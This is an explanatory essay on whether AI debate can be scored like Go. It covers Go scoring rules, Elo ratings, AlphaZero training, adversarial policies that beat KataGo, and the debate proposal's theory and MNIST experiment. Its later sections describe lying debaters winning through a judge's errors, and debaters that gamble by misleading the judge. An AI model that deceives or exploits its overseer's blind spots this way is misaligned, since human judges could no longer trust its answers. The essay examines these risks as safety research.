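# Game Results and Judges' Verdicts: Whether an AI Debate Can Be Scored Like a Game of Go

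## How can a beginner tell which of two masters played better?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, each arguing that it deserves to win. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and names the winner. That decision is the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on this contest and rewarding whichever one wins. They hoped that a judge could then get at truths which he or she could never have worked out alone, because each debater has every incentive to expose the other's errors. (Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method in which several models discuss a question and vote on the answer, which is a different thing.)

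Part of the case for debate rests on a comparison with board games, above all Go. A beginner who could not explain a single move in a game between two masters can still find out who won, because anyone can apply the scoring rules to the final position without judging the play. Perhaps a weak judge could supervise two very strong debaters in the same way. The difficulty is that a debate's win condition, meaning whatever settles who has won, is the judge's verdict, which may be wrong. The question is whether anyone can score a debate as anyone can score a game of Go, and how much of the argument for debate still holds if nobody can.

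### Counting a game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other. The game normally ends when both players pass in succession. Under American Go Association rules, the players then try to agree on which of the remaining stones could not escape capture if play continued. They occasionally disagree, and rule sets differ on what happens then, but in most games this step is routine.

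What remains is arithmetic. Under area scoring, one of the two common methods, a player gets a point for each of his stones on the board and a point for each empty intersection that only his stones surround. White also gets some compensation for moving second, commonly 7.5 points. Suppose the final board looks like this:

| | Stones on the board | Empty points surrounded | Compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
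| Black | 130 | 55 | 0 | 185 |
| White | 124 | 52 | 7.5 | 183.5 |

Black holds 185 of the board's 361 points and White holds 176. Compensation raises White's total to 183.5, so Black wins by 1.5. The half point in the compensation rules out a draw. Real games can finish even closer. In *6.1 Normal Case (4)*, a worked example of the area count, Black has 128 stones and 52 surrounded points against White's 138 and 43, so White wins by 181 to 180 (without compensation). Even a child could check that Black lost by a point, though a master might struggle to explain where he lost it.

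Chess is won differently but is about as easy to referee. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that no legal move can stop. If the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack, the game is a draw. Tournament organisers record a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. In both games a player can also resign, and strong players usually do so once they think the position is hopeless.

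"Who played better?" could mean who won, who is the stronger player, or whose moves were good. A beginner can tell who won and, with enough results, estimate who is stronger. But a beginner cannot tell which moves were good, and often experts cannot either.

### From one result to a player's strength

The winner of a single game is probably the stronger player, as Irving and colleagues remark about an amateur watching two professionals. How probably depends on the gap between them. The usual tool for this is the rating system that Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised for American chess players. It gives each player a number, R, and uses nothing but results to adjust it. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score is

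$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. Go games played with compensation that includes a half point can't be drawn, so the expected score is the probability of winning.

If A is rated 200 points above B, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so A should win about three games in four. Even with a gap this large, a spectator who sees one game and assumes the winner is the stronger player will be wrong about 24% of the time.

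A beginner can quickly become more confident about which master is stronger by seeing the results of more games. Suppose the beginner knows that one master is 200 points stronger but not which one. After one game, the odds that the winner is the stronger player are 0.76 to 0.24, or a little over 3 to 1. Each additional game in a player's lead multiplies those odds by about 3.16, so a score of 7–3 (a lead of four) brings them to about 100 to 1. This assumes that the games are independent and that neither player improves during them.

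Two masters may well be much closer than 200 points, though. With a gap of 20 points, the stronger one wins about 53% of games, so a single game is barely better than a coin toss for telling which one is stronger. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take a lead of forty wins, which would need about 700 games on average, and few human rivals ever play that many.

A recent match shows how a short series can mislead. In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. He had a two-stone handicap in his favour, roughly an extra move at the start. According to Lantz's *go lives*, Shin lost the first game and won the other two. A spectator who judged by the first game alone would have picked the wrong side to win the match, even though he had read that game's result correctly. The 2–1 score is also weak evidence of who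 would win a longer series with the same handicap.

With programs, researchers can get round the problem by having them play each other many times. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested their program AlphaZero in a 100-game Go match against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program from the same laboratory, DeepMind. AlphaZero won 60–40, a gap of about 70 points by Elo's formula. If the two programs were equally strong, AlphaZero would win 60 or more games in only about 3% of such matches, so the result is decent but not overwhelming evidence that it is stronger. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero is stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, is more convincing. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it, which implies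 a gap of more than 350 points.

None of this requires anyone to understand Go. The beginner only has to keep a tally.

### Which moves were good

Whether a move was good depends on all the ways the game could have continued after it. The game tree contains these possibilities. It starts from a position and branches into every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on until the game is over. The final positions are its end points. An actual game follows a single path from the top of the tree to one end point, so it shows only one of the ways play could have continued after each move.

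The tree lets us define a mistake exactly. The rules determine who has won at each end point, and we can classify every earlier position by working backwards. A position is winning for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position that is losing for the opponent, and losing if no move does. (This ignores draws, which the half point in Go prevents.) A mistake is a move from a winning position that leaves the opponent in a winning position.

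The definition is sound, but nobody can apply it to a full-sized game. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts the number of possible positions in Go at 10^170, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Players and commentators therefore rely on judgement. For professionals, this means experience and a trained sense of good play, but that sense can fail badly when the play is unfamiliar.

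The famous case comes from Seoul in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white one. Players normally use such a move to press the opponent's stones towards the edge, but Go Magic explains that this one was so far from the edge that it seemed to give White territory. AlphaGo put the chance that a human player would choose the move at one in ten thousand, according to Google Arts & Culture. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to Hassabis, the stone turned out about a hundred moves later to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

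So the beginner, who knew only that Lee had resigned, identified the winner correctly, while people who had studied Go all their lives misjudged the move. Part of the reason may be that AlphaGo's designers built it to maximise its probability of winning and not its margin, which is slightly different from what human players look for. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty, so some of its moves looked slack to professionals who were counting points.

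Winning one game is only weak evidence that move 37 was good. AlphaGo won four of the five games, and it might have won this one with an ordinary move in the same place.

The fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, is a warning against judging a move by the result. Lee, playing White, was losing when he played move 78, a wedge into the middle of AlphaGo's position that another leading professional called divine. AlphaGo replied badly and Lee won, his only win of the match. Yet Go Magic notes that, on modern analysis, the move should not have worked and Black was still comfortably ahead after it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of the game using KataGo, also finds that KataGo would have kept Black's lead. If so, AlphaGo's replies decided the game, and anyone who knew from the result that Lee had won would still have been wrong to infer that move 78 was sound.

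Even the best human player has trouble comparing the outcomes of strong lines of play. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed about the Shin match, thought that Shin was better than KataGo at reading out sequences of moves. But Shin might see two quite different lines, each leaving him seven to nine points ahead, and have no reliable way of telling which was better. Morse thought this kind of judgement was where the programs had become much better than people.

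### Learning from results alone

The people who built the programs did not have that judgement; the programs acquired it through training. AlphaGo first learned to predict plausible moves from games by expert players, then improved through self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself and the training rewards whatever wins. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and started from random moves. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

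Silver and colleagues describe how AlphaZero chooses its moves. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a single number, v, forecasting the game's result. Before each move, the program explores part of the game tree by simulating continuations. It favors moves that the network gives a high probability or a good forecast, and moves it has examined little so far. The search produces new move probabilities, **π**, which are usually better than the network's first guess, and the program picks its move from these. It does this for both sides until the game ends.

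Then the program applies the rules to the final position and records the result, z, as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (z − v)² is large when the forecast is far from the actual result, so reducing it makes the forecasts more accurate. The term containing **π** and **p** pulls the network's first guesses towards the moves the search weighted more heavily. The last term penalizes extreme parameter values. The improved network then plays more games against itself, and the cycle repeats.

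No human grades any of the moves. The designers supply only the rules of Go, including how to score the end of the game, and the program learns everything else about good and bad play from z. A blunder gets the same +1 as a brilliant move if the side that made it goes on to win, much as Lee's move 78 got the credit for AlphaGo's bad replies. These errors average out because the program plays an enormous number of games, and positions that favour one side lead to wins for that side more often than not. For the same reason, 700 games can separate two masters when one game cannot. After eight hours of training in Go on several thousand specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

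In this way, training turned results that a beginner could read into a judgement of moves better than any expert's. The method needs many games and a correct result for each, and systematic errors in z would not average out in the same way. The skill is also specific to the rules that produced it. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Its training rewarded it only for reaching positions that count as wins in shogi.

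## Is the result of a Go or chess game as mechanical as it looks?

Self-play only works if every game produces a correct result without anybody's help. That requires an external scoring rule, a win condition that a person or machine can apply without judging how well the players played. Scoring in Go is less mechanical than it looks, because before the points are counted, somebody has to decide which stones are dead (still on the board but unable to escape capture), and this can take skill.

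### Two ways to deal with dead stones

Japan and most of Europe play Go by *The Japanese Rules* (1989), the code of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go association. Two passes in a row stop play, but the game ends only when the players have agreed which stones are alive and which points are territory. A stone is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, or if capturing it would let its owner play a new stone that the opponent cannot capture. To apply this definition, a player has to imagine the best attack and defence, then do the same for any new stone played in that sequence. The association added 25 numbered examples to cover difficult positions.

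Strong players rarely have trouble telling whether a group is dead. Beginners often can't tell, and they may not know enough to notice that they disagree. A referee who annotated an English translation of the rules did not want to explain one of the finer points, on repeated captures, to players ranked 25 kyu, who are roughly beginners.

The result also depends on agreement more than one might expect. Once both players have confirmed it, it stands even if the game record later turns out to contain an illegal move. And if they notice after passing that some move would change the outcome, but neither asks to resume and they can't agree to end the game, both of them lose. (One annotator recommends ignoring this clause.)

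Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* solves the problem with ten short rules. The game ends after two consecutive passes, and the players apply area scoring to everything left on the board. A player who thinks an enemy stone is hopeless has to capture it before the game ends. To save time, players can agree to remove dead stones after two passes, but if they can't agree, they play on. Taylor argued for such rules partly to help recruit players, since he knew of promising beginners who had given up Go because the removal of stones at the end looked unfair.

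A tiny board is enough to make the two rule sets disagree. This position comes from *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, a teaching handout:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | White | Black | empty |
| **1** | empty | Black | empty |

White's stone is dead because Black can capture it by playing at a1. Suppose White gets 3.5 points of compensation, a figure chosen to make the game close, and both players now pass.

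Under Tromp-Taylor rules, Black gets two points for his stones and two for the empty points c1 and c2. Neither player gets a1, which touches both colours. White gets one point for her hopeless stone and 3.5 in compensation, so she wins by 4.5 to 4. Under Japanese rules, the players agree that the white stone is dead, and Black takes it off the board. Japanese scoring counts surrounded points and captured stones but not stones on the board, so Black has four points of territory and one prisoner, and wins by 5 to 3.5.

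Black could have won under either set of rules by capturing the stone before the game ended, as long as White passed in reply:

| | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor, both pass at once | 4 | 4.5 | White by 0.5 |
| Tromp-Taylor, Black captures first | 6 | 3.5 | Black by 2.5 |
| Japanese, both pass at once | 5 | 3.5 | Black by 1.5 |
| Japanese, Black captures first | 4 | 3.5 | Black by 0.5 |

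The capture is well worth making under Tromp-Taylor rules, but under Japanese rules Black loses a point by making it, because he has to fill in a point of his own territory. Players using Japanese rules therefore leave dead stones on the board and have to agree afterwards on which stones are dead.

According to the handout, the two methods seldom differ by more than a point between competent players. But *Definitions (1)*, a comparison of rule sets, finds a one-point difference in about half of even games, and one point is enough to change the winner of a very close game.

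Go programs mostly learned under area scoring. David Wu, the creator of KataGo, explained why under the name lightvector in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?* on a Go forum. Area scoring lets a program capture every dead stone without affecting the result, so a computer can settle the status of every group automatically. He noted that AlphaGo used a variation on Tromp-Taylor rules.

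KataGo trains under a mixture of rules, including a nearly Japanese set that Wu made fully mechanical. KataGo's published rules add two cleanup phases after the players pass. In the second, each move earns a point, which makes up for the point a player loses by filling in their own territory. The programs can then settle every dispute by playing it out. So a game of Go can be scored without relying on opinion, though this takes some extra moves, and a few rare positions come out differently from the official Japanese ruling.

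### When play stops early

Checkmate settles a chess game without the players having to agree on the result, but not every game reaches checkmate. Club and league matches often used to run out of time with games unfinished, and the organisers would send the position to an adjudicator, a strong player who decided whether it was a win for one side or a draw. Faster time limits have since made this rare.

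The adjudicator had to say what would happen with the best play on both sides, which nobody could calculate except in simple cases. (Computer databases now give the exact answer for positions with up to seven pieces, but many unfinished games have more.) His answer was an expert opinion, and a stronger player might have disagreed with it. A player who knew that time would soon run out could also aim for a position that would look winning to an expert, even if he had no idea how to win it.

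So someone again had to give a verdict when play stopped before the rules could decide the game. Resignation also ends a game early because of an opinion, but the opinion is that of the loser, who has no reason to give up a game he thinks he can save, though he may be wrong about his position.

Under Tromp-Taylor rules, every game of Go must end, because no move may repeat an earlier position and the number of positions is finite. But a game can still be too long to finish in practice. Irving and colleagues note that professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves, but that Tromp and Farnebäck constructed artificial games of over 10^47 moves. A computer playing a billion moves a second would need about 3 × 10^30 years to finish one. The Japanese code has no such ban on repeating positions, and if the same position recurs, the players can agree to end the game without a result.

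Ordinary games are short because both players pass once they have nothing left to gain. A player who wanted to prolong the game might be able to, and a referee with limited time would then have to stop it. Irving and colleagues suggest a way to handle a limit without an adjudicator. Suppose the limit is 100 moves and one player claims the game will take too long to resolve. They play on, and the opponent tries to win quickly. The claim is wrong if the opponent wins within 100 moves, and otherwise it stands. This test works only if the opponent is good enough to find a quick win when there is one.

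### A winner that plays badly

The winner of a game may be a terrible player, even when the scoring is mechanical and nobody disputes the result. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary played only against KataGo, so it did not have to become good at Go in general. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed any position to that network but had no access to the network's parameters. A program that starts from random play loses every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

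The first adversary won on a scoring technicality. It surrounded one corner and left some stones in the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and under Tromp-Taylor rules the leftover stones prevented KataGo from scoring the empty points around them. KataGo made much the same mistake as Black on the six-point board. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is roughly as good as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

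KataGo lost these games under the rules in force, although two people at a board might well have agreed that it had won. It had trained under these rules more than any others, and the researchers had set it to play by them, with its optional features for human-style scoring switched off. The weakness was easy to patch. Once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while there was still something to play for, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

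They then trained another adversary against the patched version, and its wins did not depend on the choice of scoring rule. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of these games with commentary, suggests that someone who had played for a few months might have found some of the saving moves that KataGo missed.

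This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million continuations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Human players could copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

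Yet both adversaries lose to amateurs. By Elo's formula, a score of 97.3% against KataGo puts the ring-building adversary more than 600 points above it. But no system that gives each player a single rating can represent results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Someone could record all the adversary's wins correctly and still be badly wrong to conclude that it was the better Go player.

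### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, which again searched 4,096 continuations per move.

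Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In each case they trained new attackers against the defended program:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Continuations per move for KataGo or its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
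| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program with a different network design (a vision transformer) | 78% | 65,536 |

They also found an attack unrelated to rings, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and could not legally recapture. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 continuations per move, but it did much worse when KataGo searched further.

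The defences generally forced attackers to use more computing power than before, but no published defence has yet held up against a freshly trained attacker. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program completely. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. The May 2024 network appears to be the newest that anyone has publicly tested in this way, so it is unclear how vulnerable today's KataGo is.

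The transformer's failure makes it less likely that the old network design was to blame. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because it always gives a program an opponent with exactly the same weaknesses. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, building one carries no risk, and the program can go on building them through millions of correctly scored games.

### What makes a result free

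A beginner can determine the result correctly only if the rules are fixed before play begins, the game is finished, and checking the final position is much easier than playing well. Go under Tromp-Taylor rules meets all three conditions in practice. Under Japanese rules, checking the final position requires some of the skill needed to play well. An adjudicated chess game fails the second condition because it was never finished.

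That is enough to establish who won. But treating the win as evidence of good play, or training a program on it, also requires an opponent who can punish the particular mistakes the player makes, and a high rating doesn't guarantee that. A beginner can see that a game has ended and that the count is right, but can't tell whether the loser missed an easy refutation. Experts can miss weaknesses too. Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before the team trained a program to look for one.

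## What did the debate proposal borrow from Go?

Even with these weaknesses, Go programs became far stronger than anyone who could have graded their moves. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that nobody could have trained AlphaGo by rewarding moves that experts approved of, because some of its moves looked wrong to them. Irving and colleagues expected the same problem with AI systems that answer questions, since rewarding the answers people approve of works only while people can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

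In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that AlphaGo was one of the reasons he thought of debate. He had been considering a second AI system to explain the first one's answers, then a third to explain the explanations, but the idea had seemed ridiculous. After AlphaGo, he realised that if each system had to find flaws in what the previous one had said, the chain became a game that one side wins and the other loses, and programs were already very good at such games.

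### The game and its central claim

In the simplest version of the game, the debaters state their answers, which may be the same, and then argue in a limited number of statements. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn by self-play. After training, a user can skip the argument and take the opening answer, because a debater that has learned to prepare for criticism should open with an answer it can defend. People are too slow to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and using its predictions to settle most debates.

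The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Only experiments can settle whether that is true for a particular kind of question and judge. If it is, a liar will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues hope that self-play would find this strategy, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as ones trained without safety measures.

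The proposal's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind. The judge can't end it when he feels sure, since he might have felt sure after hearing "Bali" and again after hearing that the passport would be late.

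The debaters never discuss Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, because each is supposed to choose the strongest line of argument available and stick to it. If Alice had responded to Bob's "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bob had already found somewhere better than her first answer. Changing your mind is reasonable in ordinary conversation, but in this debate it amounts to admitting that your first answer wasn't the best.

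As in Go, resigning depends on the loser's opinion, but here the opinion is about what the judge will believe.

### A game of Go as a debate

Irving and colleagues also treat a game of Go as a debate. Suppose the question is "What is the best move?" and AlphaZero proposes one. Only someone roughly as strong as AlphaZero can assess the move directly. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the first can reply, and so on until the game is over. Then even a novice can judge the debate by checking which side has the higher score. On this view, AlphaZero is a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. They say this gives them confidence that debate can reach superhuman performance.

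Replacing the rules with a judge changes one step of training. Silver and colleagues used the rules of Go to get the result, z. Training by debate would instead set z to +1 for the debater the judge preferred. The rest of the training loop could stay the same, and the dispute over the comparison is largely about how much this one change matters.

The comparison also explains why a debate can be short. The full case for Bali includes every argument for and against every destination, which is too much to show anyone. But if two strong debaters each make the best arguments they can find, their one path through the tree of possible arguments is evidence about the rest of the tree, because a debater with a better argument would have used it. Similarly, a single game of Go between strong players is some evidence about which first move is best.

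This argument depends on strong players as well as a reliable result. KataGo's self-play games were poor evidence about ring attacks because neither side knew how to carry one out. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute an example from debate, in which Alice claims that there are no black swans when in fact there is exactly one. Bob can win by pointing to it, but only if he can find it. If he can't, the judge learns very little from his failure to object.

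Irving and colleagues return to Go when they consider a debate of 100 statements and a judge who can follow only three at a time. An amateur can check that each move in a game is legal and then look at the final score, without understanding how the moves fit together. In theory, such a judge is good enough for debate too, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

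The amateur's difficulty in picking out mistakes matters for one variant of debate in the proposal. In this variant, a new pair of debaters makes each pair of statements, so nobody has a motive to defend an earlier lie. The judge would have to decide who did better at every step, which may be much harder than judging the debate as a whole.

The proposal also borrowed some smaller ideas from Go. White gets extra points for moving second, and similar compensation could offset any advantage from speaking first or last in a debate. But the judge would have to award points instead of just naming a winner, and Irving and colleagues don't know how to ask for such scores. They also note that a Go player who is behind will often start a large fight, because losing by twenty points is no worse than losing by one. A debater who is behind has the same reason to gamble. It might look for a subtle argument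 that could turn out to be important, which would be useful, or it might try to mislead the judge.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* observes that any two-player zero-sum game can serve as a debate about who should win it. Few real problems come in that form, but the 2018 paper's main theoretical argument is that a surprisingly large class of problems can be rewritten as games with an easily checked ending.

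### What a fast judge can decide

For this argument, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer procedure, H, that accepts or rejects its input. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

Without debaters, H has to answer the question q by itself. With one debater, Alice can supply something for H to check, such as a completed sudoku grid. With two, Alice supplies x, Bob replies with y, and H decides. Alice can be sure of winning if

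$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

This means "there is an x such that, for all y, H accepts". In the holiday example, x is Alice's destination, y is Bob's, and H accepts if x is at least as good as y. Alice can guarantee a win only by naming the best destination, since Bob could beat any other choice by naming a better one. Optimal play therefore finds the best of all the destinations, even though H compares only two.

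Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all":

| Moves by the debaters | When the answer is yes | Problems this can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One | There is an x such that H accepts | NP |
| Two | There is an x such that, for all y, H accepts | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | The same pattern, alternating to the end | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists strongly suspect that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

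By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because it uses a textbook result that every such problem can be written as an alternating formula of this kind. Alice chooses the "there is" values and tries to make H accept, while Bob chooses the "for all" values and tries to make it reject. As in Go, working backwards from the possible endings shows who can force a win.

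### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the primes below a very large number. A small case shows how this works. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven.

She now has to say how many are in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her claim about the upper half. The two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way:

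| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 only | 1 | 0 |

H checks the sums along the way and then tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Bob wins. If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count at every step, and Bob could not have won.

Doubling the range adds only one round. To count the primes below 2^100 (about 10^30), the debaters need 100 rounds and H needs to test one number. The fastest direct counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^50, or 10^15, steps.

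But Bob has to know the true counts. If Alice keeps her lie in one half each round and Bob guesses which half, he has a 50% chance of guessing wrong each round. Once he does, Alice can tell the truth for the rest of the game and win. He would catch her one time in 16 in the small game and about one time in 10^30 in the large one.

H also has to be right about the last number. In the theorem it always is, because the proof starts with an H that makes the formula true exactly when the correct answer is yes. A debater can't persuade H to accept 15 as a prime, just as a Go player can't raise his score by arguing.

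Suppose instead that the judge believes 15 is prime but is right about the other fifteen numbers. Alice can say that there are seven primes, count 15 as one of them, and win whatever Bob does. If she correctly says six, Bob can steer the debate to 15 and beat her. The judge is right about 94% of the numbers, but optimal play now gives the wrong answer every time because the debaters choose which number he judges.

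Irving and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They call the complexity results "analogies only" and list among the theory's shortcomings that its judges are "limited but free of error". They also found that halving the disputed range works for checking a long simulation if every step is predictable, but can fail if the steps are random, because Alice can choose random events that each look plausible but together produce a very improbable outcome. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later developed the theory further, with a protocol that limits how many human judgements training requires.

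### Digits from six pixels

The language models of 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The debaters could see the whole image, but the judge saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal.

The judge was a small neural network. Before any debates, the researchers trained it on labelled images of digits, showing it six randomly chosen pixels from each digit's strokes. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Another judge, trained on four pixels per image, was right 48.2% of the time. The researchers then froze both judges, so neither learned from the debates.

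In each game, an honest debater argued for the true digit and a liar argued for a different one. They announced their digits and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. At the end, the judge gave every digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. The debaters, which were not trained, chose each move by search, simulating 10,000 continuations and consulting the frozen judge at the end of each one.

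In their blog post, Irving and colleagues describe a game with an image of a 5. The liar claimed it was a 6 and revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom. The honest debater replied by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

A judge choosing between two digits has an easier task than one choosing among ten. To make up for this, the researchers let the liar try all nine wrong digits for each image, and counted the image as a win for honesty only if every lie failed. They also ran a version in which the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge's top choice was any wrong one:

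| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

A judge did much better with pixels chosen half by an honest debater and half by a liar than with pixels chosen at random. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one answer. Moving second also helped the honest debater a little. With six pixels and a committed liar, it won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

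With random pixels, the judge's errors were fairly scattered, but in debates most came from the liar passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Whatever the cause, the search found the judge's weak points. This is a small example of judge exploitation, or winning verdicts through the judge's errors instead of by being right.

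The researchers could have trained the judge and debaters together, but they thought this would be a particularly bad test because correcting the judge after each game would have required the true digit, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can supply. A judge trained beforehand is more like a person, who arrives with some knowledge of the world. The experiment still relied on ground truth, since the judge was trained entirely on labelled images and the researchers needed the labels to decide which debater was honest. But unlike the theorem, the experiment involved a judge that made mistakes, and debate still helped.

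A network that misreads sparse pixels provides weak evidence about people, since it doesn't have much in common with a person who reasons badly. The first findings that debates between language models help a judge came six years later, in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

The team also built a website where people could play the two debaters and the judge. The debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge, who couldn't see the photo. In informal games, the honest player usually won. But *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), a call for experiments with human judges, warned that this might not carry over to AI debaters. For example, a judge could give each player 15 seconds to list as many details of the photo as possible, which is easy for someone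 describing a real photo but hard for a human who is making one up.

### Can people judge well enough?

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that human flaws were the most important reason for concern about debate. One such flaw is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of whether its reasoning is sound. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob has only one line of argument to change the judge's mind, and it may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest having several judges vote, giving more weight to the better judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly.

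Even an unbiased judge might not understand the debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge might be able to check without knowing what the terms mean. The researchers expected this to make readers uneasy, because a debater might get away with a step that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. The researchers would be content with a debate that ended in an honest admission of ignorance, but thought successful lies could be disastrous.

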